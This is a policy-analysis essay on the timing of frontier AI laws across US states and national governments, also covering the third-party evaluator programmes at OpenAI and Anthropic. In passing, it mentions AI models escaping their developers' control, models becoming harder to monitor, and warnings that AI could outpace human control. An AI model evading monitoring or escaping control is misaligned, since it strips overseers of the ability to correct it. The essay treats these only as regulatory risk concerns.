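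On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. By its own account, Anthropic had begun to carry out its pledge.

OpenAI has carried out a narrower version. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. They can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of them.

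In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had very narrow access. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's conversations are mostly limited to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to others, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

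*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which give the evaluators some protection against censorship. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access.

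He also notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the promise. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI signed that accord 17 days after Altman's pledge, so competition with Anthropic may explain the pledge better than it explains the programme that followed.

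Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will work inside OpenAI for four months. If the team started when OpenAI announced the programme, it will finish around mid-March 2027. Another developer that admitted evaluators in December 2026 could copy the terms of Apollo's access but could not yet know what the team would find.

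## When US states adopted frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois adopted frontier AI laws between 29 September 2025 and 6 July 2026. New York and Illinois had little time to learn from California's results, because New York's governor signed before California's law took effect and Illinois legislators voted less than five months after it did. Both states took much of their text from California, so it clearly influenced what their laws contain, but its influence on when they passed is much less clear. Colorado, Virginia and Utah are a useful comparison because they held back in the same months.

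### California's first attempt

California needed two attempts to pass its law. Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have placed duties on developers, auditors and companies that supply computing power. It also contained a "kill switch" requirement to shut down a model completely if it became too dangerous. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry, and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency, as CSIS recounts. Three months later Newsom signed Wiener's much less demanding Senate Bill 53.

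California therefore went without a frontier law for another year, although no other state had one it could learn from. It relied on expert advice instead.

The veto was a political result that other states could see immediately. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contains a kill switch. Legislators may have learned from the veto that such a provision could keep a bill from becoming law, or the same companies may have objected to it in every state. Legislators had no evidence on whether a kill switch would work, because no state had tried one. Newsom's own panel revived the idea in November 2026.

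### What New York and Illinois copied

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted its law. New York became a follower only in December, when Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of California's weaker law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators negotiated some stronger terms back in.

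Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and signed on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. It repeals the December text and replaces it with a new article, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York therefore decided to adopt the law in December but enacted its replacement wording in March.

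| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; new text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large developers | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
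| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Probably the same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's definition of catastrophic risk is uncertain because summaries of the law disagree. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note by the law firm Skadden, lists two differences from California's law: a threshold of 100 people, and an added requirement that a model cost more than $100 million in computing. But the cost requirement was in the original bill. The final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The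 100-person figure probably comes from the original bill too.

Under all three laws, a catastrophic risk must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York shortened California's reporting deadline to 72 hours and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois then copied from New York as well as California, adopting the 72-hour deadline and the same maximum penalties. Its bill also has sections headed "Large frontier developer disclosure" and "Duties and obligations", as New York's does.

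New York's law would not take effect until January 2027, so no developer had yet had to comply with its provisions when Illinois copied them. This is strong evidence against the idea that states wait for a leader's results before adopting similar rules.

### The audit that two states dropped

Illinois also revived the idea of requiring outside audits, which had twice failed politically. New York's original bill required them, but opponents had the requirement removed. California's legislature added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote, according to CSIS.

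Under the Illinois law, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on what it finds. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well the developer's internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Outsiders cannot get the unredacted version through the state's public records law, so other states will learn only part of what the auditors find.

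The audit also has a limited purpose. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer could pass and still release a risky model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Illinois went ahead with mandatory audits, even though the fate of such proposals elsewhere gave legislators little reason to expect them to pass.

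### How long California's law had been in effect

The table compares each decision with the start of California's law on 1 January 2026.

| Decision | Date | SB 53 in effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York's legislature passes RAISE | June 2025 | California had not passed SB 53 |
| Hochul signs RAISE | 19 December 2025 | Not for another 13 days |
| New York's legislature receives the amendment | 6 January 2026 | 5 days |
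| Hochul signs the amendment | 27 March 2026 | 85 days |
| Illinois' legislature passes SB 315 | 29 May 2026 | 148 days |
| Pritzker signs SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 186 days |

New York signed its act in December 2025, the month before California's SB 53 was due to take effect, so it could not have waited for that law's results. The New York Law Journal (2025) observed after the signing that the act went no further in substance than SB 53. New York had had 81 days to read SB 53, long enough to judge its drafting and how companies had received it.

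Illinois could have seen that large developers had published the frameworks California required, and that California's law was still in force despite federal opposition. But no public evidence yet showed whether the law had reduced harm. If Illinois was waiting for a result, the only one available was an early sign that companies could comply.

The Illinois law doesn't require developers to publish frameworks until two years after California's duty began, which gives Illinois legislators more time to watch California and amend their own law before its main requirements apply. A state can therefore adopt a law early and still use a leader's results, although the signing date won't show this. Levi and colleagues note that the delay also gives developers time to prepare.

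### The reasons that governors and sponsors gave

Hochul's main reason was uniformity. In her signing statement, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said the law builds on California's to create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that companies had also pressed for a weaker bill.

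To a governor who wants uniform rules, the fact that California has adopted a law matters much more than how well the law works. Waiting for an evaluation would only leave the governor's state and California with different rules for longer.

Illinois politicians also wanted a common standard. According to Dougherty, they estimated that the three states have about 20 per cent of the US population but 40 per cent of its AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to pass a similar law, and the bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said Illinois was "not willing to wait for Congress to act". She argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

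The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, instead cited an AI-inspired mass shooting, an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release to the public. These are reasons to think the risk is real, but they don't show that California's rules reduce it.

Support from the companies it would regulate made the bill easier to pass. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their rules. Anthropic described itself as the first AI lab to support the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

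One objection amounted to an argument for waiting. On 20 May Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, warned that without national standards or certification, auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. The legislature passed the bill nine days later.

None of these politicians cited evidence that SB 53 had worked. Illinois legislators may have consulted colleagues in California privately, but they had every reason to cite any success there publicly in support of their own bill.

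### Whom states copy

Research on AI policy for schools gives a broader picture of how states borrow from each other. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, studied the advice on using AI published by education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico. They traced 5,351 references in these documents to 328 sources and counted how often one state cited another.

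Twenty-one of the 36 departments cited at least one other state, making 61 citations in all. Memon and colleagues classified only eight of these as explicit adoptions, meaning the department took something specific from another state and acknowledged it. North Dakota, for example, built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI. The other 53 were footnotes, reference-list entries or suggested reading.

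Most citations went to a few states that had published early, such as Oregon, North Carolina and Washington. But only four states cited California, which published second, in September 2023.

States relied more on outside organisations. Twenty-eight cited TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative that publishes model guidance. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, while Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Two states can therefore have nearly identical text without either having looked at the other's. States in the same region had no more sources in common than states in different regions.

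Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while several states were debating their frontier AI bills, and Secure AI worked on the Illinois bill. Some of the similarity between state laws may therefore come from outside organisations rather than from states copying each other. New York almost certainly copied California, though, because its governor proposed California's exact wording.

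Memon and colleagues found no significant partisan pattern in how states' school guidance covered responsible use and equity, whereas DellaVigna and Kim found strong party alignment across 602 policies. Memon and colleagues studied only 36 documents, so they could have missed a modest difference. Party may also matter less for school guidance than for a law on AI developers, because the guidance is nonbinding and comes from education departments rather than legislatures.

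### Colorado's retreat

Colorado led on a different kind of AI law with its 2024 act on high-risk systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, while lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department were still pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A court order has paused enforcement of the new law.

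Colorado's retreat does not appear to have made Connecticut or Illinois more cautious, as it should have if states wait to see what happens to a leader. Connecticut was considering Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law, at the same time. On 7 May the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Illinois legislators passed SB 315 15 days after Polis signed Colorado's replacement law.

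These decisions are a weak test of whether states wait for a leader's results, because the laws differ. Colorado's act covered the many businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. The Illinois law places its main duties on a few very large developers, and two of the best known supported it. A legislator could have concluded from Colorado that a narrow law was safer, but that would have affected what a state adopted more than when it acted.

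Colorado may also have retreated because of federal pressure. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says a December 2025 executive order caused Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back AI legislation. It doesn't establish what the three states would have done without the order, and Colorado also faced xAI's lawsuit.

### Virginia and Utah put off a decision

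Virginia chose to study independent verification of AI safety before adopting it. On 13 April 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger signed two bills, SB 384 and HB 797, that direct the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine whether it is feasible. Under the proposed system, developed by Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for the idea, the state would set safety goals and authorise private organisations to check AI products against them. The bills authorise only a study and give companies no new duties, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *The State AI Regulation Sprint*.

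Virginia's delay is deliberate and shows that legislators are willing to gather information before they regulate. But the state is not yet free-riding on another state's experiment, because no state required annual audits when Spanberger signed the bills, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. If the commission finishes before then, it will have to rely on expert opinion, experience in other industries and companies' voluntary arrangements, much as California did after its veto. If Virginia postpones legislation until the first Illinois audit reports come out, the waiting explanation will fit much better.

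Utah's case is more ambiguous. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He plans to reintroduce it in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy" when describing how they could provide examples for Congress, but he hasn't said that he is waiting for California's results.

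Utah legislators are also debating whether to require audits. They want to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and to avoid expanding the government. Experience in Illinois could eventually help with conflicts of interest, but in the coming session Utah will be able to copy only the rules Illinois wrote to prevent them.

### Federal preemption as a reason to hurry or wait

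States have a reason to wait if they expect a federal law to override all state laws. If they expect it to exempt laws already in force, they have a reason to act before it passes. If the federal law instead sets a minimum, or "floor", it would override only weaker state laws, so a state that wants strict rules risks little by acting early.

Congress and the White House have tried several approaches to limiting state AI laws since 2025. The first was a ten-year ban, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. New York's legislature passed RAISE while Congress was still considering the ban. The threat of a ban may have made the bill's sponsors keener to act, but the sequence of events alone can't show that.

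On 11 December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with laws the administration considered onerous. Hochul signed RAISE eight days later. The legislature had passed the bill in June, so she would soon have had to decide on it even without the order, though CIO Dive called her signing "a shot across the bow" at the order. Illinois also went ahead despite the order.

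The federal proposals of 2026 gave states changing reasons to hurry or wait. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House draft of 4 June would have preempted state AI laws for three years. The draft can't have prompted the Illinois legislature to act, because it had passed its bill, SB 315, the week before. Illinois had planned for a federal law, however. Developers can satisfy SB 315 by complying with a federal rule that the state accepts, if that rule also requires equivalent outside audits.

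On 23 July the draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If "new" refers only to obligations created after the federal law, states had a reason to act quickly. But by late October, no other state had joined the three with frontier laws. This is weak evidence about how states respond to preemption, because most legislatures do not meet in the second half of the year.

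The incentive changed again after the midterm elections of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan proposed turning the bill into a federal floor. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three days later, governors from both parties called for a national framework that preserves state authority, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Now that a federal floor is possible, a state that wants audits has less reason to fear that Congress will cancel them.

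A state that waits for certainty about federal law may wait a long time. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and EPIC's director did not expect one. CCIA's leader expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. By late November, no court had settled whether the administration could override state AI laws without Congress. Illinois adopted its law before that dispute was resolved.

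### Why three adoptions are so few

Researchers will find it hard to determine statistically what drove these adoptions because there have been so few. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by CCIA's count, but only two were frontier laws, and Illinois brought the total to three.

Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, show that studying a policy's spread too early can be misleading. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states had eventually adopted and estimated whether states were following their neighbours or states with similar ideologies. They first used only the data up to the fifth year in which any state adopted the policy. They then added the next year with an adoption and repeated the analysis until they had used all the data.

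The estimated effect of neighbours changed substantially until about 20 states had adopted a policy, and its statistical significance could change even later. For anti-hazing laws, ideology appeared to matter when 16 to 19 states had adopted them, but not before or after. In 2018 Mallinson and a co-author found that medical marijuana laws were spreading between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when they later added more adoptions.

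Mallinson and Jansa used the same general model for all 83 policies and left out factors specific to each, so their estimates show how easily conclusions change but don't explain why any particular policy spread. Mallinson and Jansa consider AI policy worth studying throughout its spread, provided that researchers don't generalise from the early stages.

New York and Illinois acted before California had many results, but this is limited evidence that states in general don't wait. The first states to adopt a policy tend to have more resources and wider contacts, while later ones need more persuading. New York and Illinois are large states whose governments already wanted to regulate AI. More hesitant states may still be waiting for California's results.

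Michigan and Massachusetts were considering frontier AI bills in June 2026, and Michigan's would require outside audits. If Illinois's audit reports in 2028 or 2029 were encouraging and Michigan passed its bill soon after, that would be the first good evidence that states wait for a leader's results. Party control could lead states to adopt laws sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if all six passed frontier laws in 2027, only nine states would have them, less than half the number at which Mallinson and Jansa's estimates began to stabilize.

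## When national governments adopted or postponed AI laws

Governments outside Europe have had much longer to study a leader than New York and Illinois had. The European Union, treated here as one government, proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and brought it into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission calls it the world's first legal framework on AI on its *AI Act* page, although China already had binding rules for particular AI services.

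None of the EU AI Act's duties applied when it came into force. They are starting in stages until 2028, so other governments could read the law for years before they could see it applied. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam passed their own laws in that time. The United Kingdom, Brazil and Canada did not, so they are the most likely to have been waiting for European results, but they gave other reasons for their delays.

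### What the EU's law had shown by each date

The table shows the dates now in force, as set out in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

| Date | What begins | What another government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Only what the text contains |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Whether companies give up banned practices |
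| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Which developers cooperate when nobody can fine them |
| 2 August 2026 | Powers to enforce those duties; rules on disclosing AI-made content | How the EU uses its powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Whether the bans remove such systems from the market |
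| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Whether ordinary businesses can comply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | The same for manufacturers |

The powers that began in August 2026 matter most for frontier developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can now evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

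The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests include extra questions for developers of the most capable models. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

In the autumn the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November mentions no fine or removal so far.

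On 2 December, the day the new bans began, the Commission also used a separate law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

By early December 2026, another government could see that the EU was asking serious questions, but it could not see the companies' answers or tell whether the Commission would punish a bad one. It also had reason to doubt that the Commission could check the answers thoroughly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and according to the open letter, the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations about themselves.

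### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them by 16 months and the duties for high-risk products by a year. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for high-risk uses would have applied.

The EU's official reason for needing more time was that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. A company that must show its hiring software is accurate enough needs to know how to measure accuracy, and an authority has to check the result. Germany had established its enforcement framework by November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), more than two years after the Act entered into force.

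The politics had also changed. AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable*, a blog post from March 2026, traces the delay to two reports on Europe's competitiveness and a November 2024 declaration by EU leaders calling for a "simplification revolution". The two explanations can both be true, since missing standards gave the EU a practical reason to postpone the rules, and worry about falling behind made postponing them more attractive than rushing to finish the standards.

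AI Central also describes an earlier version of the Omnibus under which the duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties could begin before the standards are finished.

The EU also tightened some rules in the same law. The new bans cover systems designed to make sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that they also cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable outcome and the developer lacks adequate safeguards.

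The postponement was an early result for followers because it showed that 24 months was too little time to prepare for the high-risk duties. Like Colorado's repeal, it gave no information about how the rules would have worked, because they had never applied.

### Three governments that legislated early

The next table shows how far the EU had got when six other governments acted or put off acting.

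| Government | Decision | State of the EU's regime |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 | In force, but no duties yet |
| Canada | Lost its AI bill on 6 January 2025 | In force, but no duties yet |
| Japan | Passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025 | Bans only |
| Vietnam | Passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025 | Duties on model developers, but no power to fine them |
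| United Kingdom | Left AI out of its legislative programme in May 2026 | The same |
| Brazil | Postponed a vote on its AI bill in June and July 2026 | The same |

South Korea's legislature passed its AI law 38 days before the EU's first AI bans applied. The law took effect on 22 January 2026, more than six months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Legislators could study the text of the EU's law, and their "high-impact" category of AI resembles its high-risk one, but there was no evidence yet of how the EU's rules worked in practice. The South Korean law's stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive.

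South Korea then gave companies time to adjust, using the law's first year mainly for guidance instead of penalties. Frederico Costa, who leads AI policy in the region for Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, called this the right order. He argued that rules work best when standards and guidance are already in place, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026), a report for the South Korean news service Newspim. The EU had run into trouble on this point. South Korea may have learned from that, but it could also have seen from its own preparations that companies weren't ready.

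Costa often mentions South Korea to other governments that are writing AI rules, which could make the country a leader in its own right. He recommends its lenient start, and a company affected by the rules has an obvious interest in recommending one. A year with few penalties also produces little evidence about whether the duties work.

Japan's AI law is so different from the EU's that it barely counts as following it. The law aims to promote the development and use of AI, and it relies on guidance and companies' cooperation rather than fines. Because the law imposed no strict rules, Japan could adopt it without waiting to see whether such rules were workable.

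Vietnam is a better test because its law, like the EU's, sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses. The National Assembly passed it three weeks after the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in Europe, even though that proposal suggested such rules might be hard to carry out. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already in use have another 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. Vietnam therefore has time to change its rules if the preparations go badly.

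None of the three governments could have known whether the EU's main duties were working. Domestic goals, and perhaps the wish to have a modern AI law when others were adopting them, explain their timing better.

### The United Kingdom's missing bill

The UK government promised "appropriate legislation" for frontier models in 2024 and repeated the promise in 2025. In May 2026, the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, contained 37 bills, none of them on AI, according to AI Central's *Passing The Buck* (2026). By then ministers had concluded that existing regulators should deal with AI where people use it. In January they had asked 19 regulators, including those for finance, broadcasting and data protection, to publish their plans.

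That is an argument that the UK doesn't need a general AI law. A favorable report on the EU's regime might weaken it, but ministers had not presented their decision as provisional while they waited for one.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an event at the Labour Party's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports his claim that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. A lawyer she quotes thought he was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model on copyrighted material without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Even if the minister were right, the law would not protect Britain from models that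 companies train abroad, which include most of those that worry the government.

Narayan gave a fuller official account on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary," but he stressed two difficulties. Capable models now circulate openly, so no single country can deal with the risks alone, and laws achieve little without people who can enforce them. He gave the example of Britain's early factory laws, which failed to protect child workers because the state had no inspectors until 1833.

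Narayan counted more than a hundred technical experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, while the EU had 36 people in its evaluation unit. The comparison is rough because the EU's AI Office has other staff too. Still, a shortage of people who understand AI seems a weak reason for the UK to wait if the EU has already started to enforce its law with fewer evaluators.

The institute's focus on the models' abilities and safeguards also shows that the government wants evidence that can show whether a law is needed. Finding out whether a law like the EU's is effective would require a study of the EU's enforcement, which Narayan's speech did not promise.

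The UK government plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If Parliament passes the amendments, the UK could have one part of a frontier AI regime without passing an AI act, and a list of AI laws might leave that part out.

### Waiting for an agreement

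In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He also cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

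Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* said the attack and the letter had changed Burnham's priorities, since he had treated AI as a fairly minor issue when he took office. But no bill had followed. Khan (2026) noted the next day, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, that the government had set out four principles and was refusing to commit to new laws.

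Burnham's main proposal was an international "Manchester compact" on AI. He wants members of the G20 group of large economies to sign it at their November 2027 summit, during the UK's year as chair, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The headline on the official statement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), called for humans to remain in control of AI.

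So the UK may well be waiting for other governments to agree rather than for a leader's results. A developer reasons similarly when it promises strict safeguards only if its rivals adopt them too. An agreement might solve the problem Narayan described, but even clear proof that the EU's rules worked would not, because a British law would still have limited power over models developed and released elsewhere.

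The timetable supports this reading, though not conclusively. The summit is due a month before the EU's duties for high-risk uses begin, so G20 leaders would sign before seeing those duties in operation. But they could draw on about 15 months of enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, which is more useful for a compact about controlling frontier AI.

Pressure from the United States is harder to assess. The Trump administration had temporarily stopped testing bodies outside the US from examining frontier models, and Narayan announced in October that the British institute had resumed its tests. Britain depends on American companies and officials for this access, so its government has a reason not to annoy them. Ministers did not give this as their reason for having no bill, but they would be unlikely to say so publicly even if it were true.

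### Brazil's postponed vote and Canada's lost bill

Brazil's AI bill drew on the EU's proposals from early on. The Senate approved it in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 but has not voted on it.

On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because his colleagues were still writing the text and had to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The talks matter because any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the Senate. In July, legislators postponed the decision until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). As of 5 November, the deputy in charge of the committee's opinion had still not delivered it (The Rio Times, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

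These reasons are all domestic. Waiting for European results is also less useful because most of the bill's rules would start 730 days after publication. Brazil's legislators could pass the bill and still learn from Europe before those rules took effect. If Brazil had published the law on the last day of 2026, those rules would have begun at the end of December 2028, after the start date of every duty in the EU's timetable.

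In the meantime, the same Chamber approved another technology bill, on competition in digital markets, in early December. The government had presented it as following recent examples in Germany, Japan and Britain, according to FPOP's *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. Brazilian politicians are evidently willing to cite foreign examples when these help their case. Here they cited the fact that other countries had acted, which fits imitation at least as well as learning.

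Canada's bill ended more abruptly. The government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It lapsed, along with other unfinished bills, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and Parliament's session ended. No duties under the EU's AI law applied yet, and nobody stopped the Canadian bill to see how that law would work. The next government put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI, which helps to explain why it didn't hurry to replace the bill.

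Like the UK, Canada has shown interest in international rules. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to support Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI.

### What a government's silence is worth

In these explanations, no government said it was waiting to see how the European law works. The governments may not have been waiting, or they may have had reasons not to say so.

Waiting for evidence is usually a respectable reason for delay. It makes a government look careful and commits it to very little, so even a government with other motives might use it as an excuse. If a government postpones an AI law without giving this reason, that is some evidence that it isn't waiting. An invented example shows roughly how much. Suppose a government that postpones a law is as likely to be waiting for a leader's results as not, and that the chance of it saying it is waiting is 60 per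 cent if this is true and 20 per cent if it isn't. If the government says nothing about waiting, the chance that it is waiting falls from one in two to one in three.

That is a real reduction but far from proof. The reduction would be smaller for a government with a special reason to stay silent. The UK might have one, because ministers who praised the EU as an example could reopen old arguments about Brexit.

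A government's actions can show better than its statements whether it is waiting for the EU's results. A government that was waiting would probably ask officials to study the EU's enforcement, or set a date to review its decision after the first cases. Virginia did something similar when it ordered a study of outside verification before legislating. Britain and Brazil took no such step when they delayed their laws. But if either passed a law soon after the EU's first fine, the lack of such a step would be weaker evidence that it hadn't been waiting.

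### Whether the EU's delay spread

Other governments could have treated the EU's postponement as permission to delay. AI Central argues that something similar was happening in the spring of 2026, when the United States was deferring its rules, the EU was revising its own, and Britain had given up its preferred approach to AI and copyright.

British ministers preferred to rely on existing regulators, and Brazilian leaders pointed to an unfinished text, the Senate and an election. Neither government cited the EU's delay to justify its own, so their reasons do not suggest that postponement simply spread from one government to another. South Korea brought its AI law into force two months after the European Commission proposed the EU delay, and Vietnam's law took effect a few weeks later.

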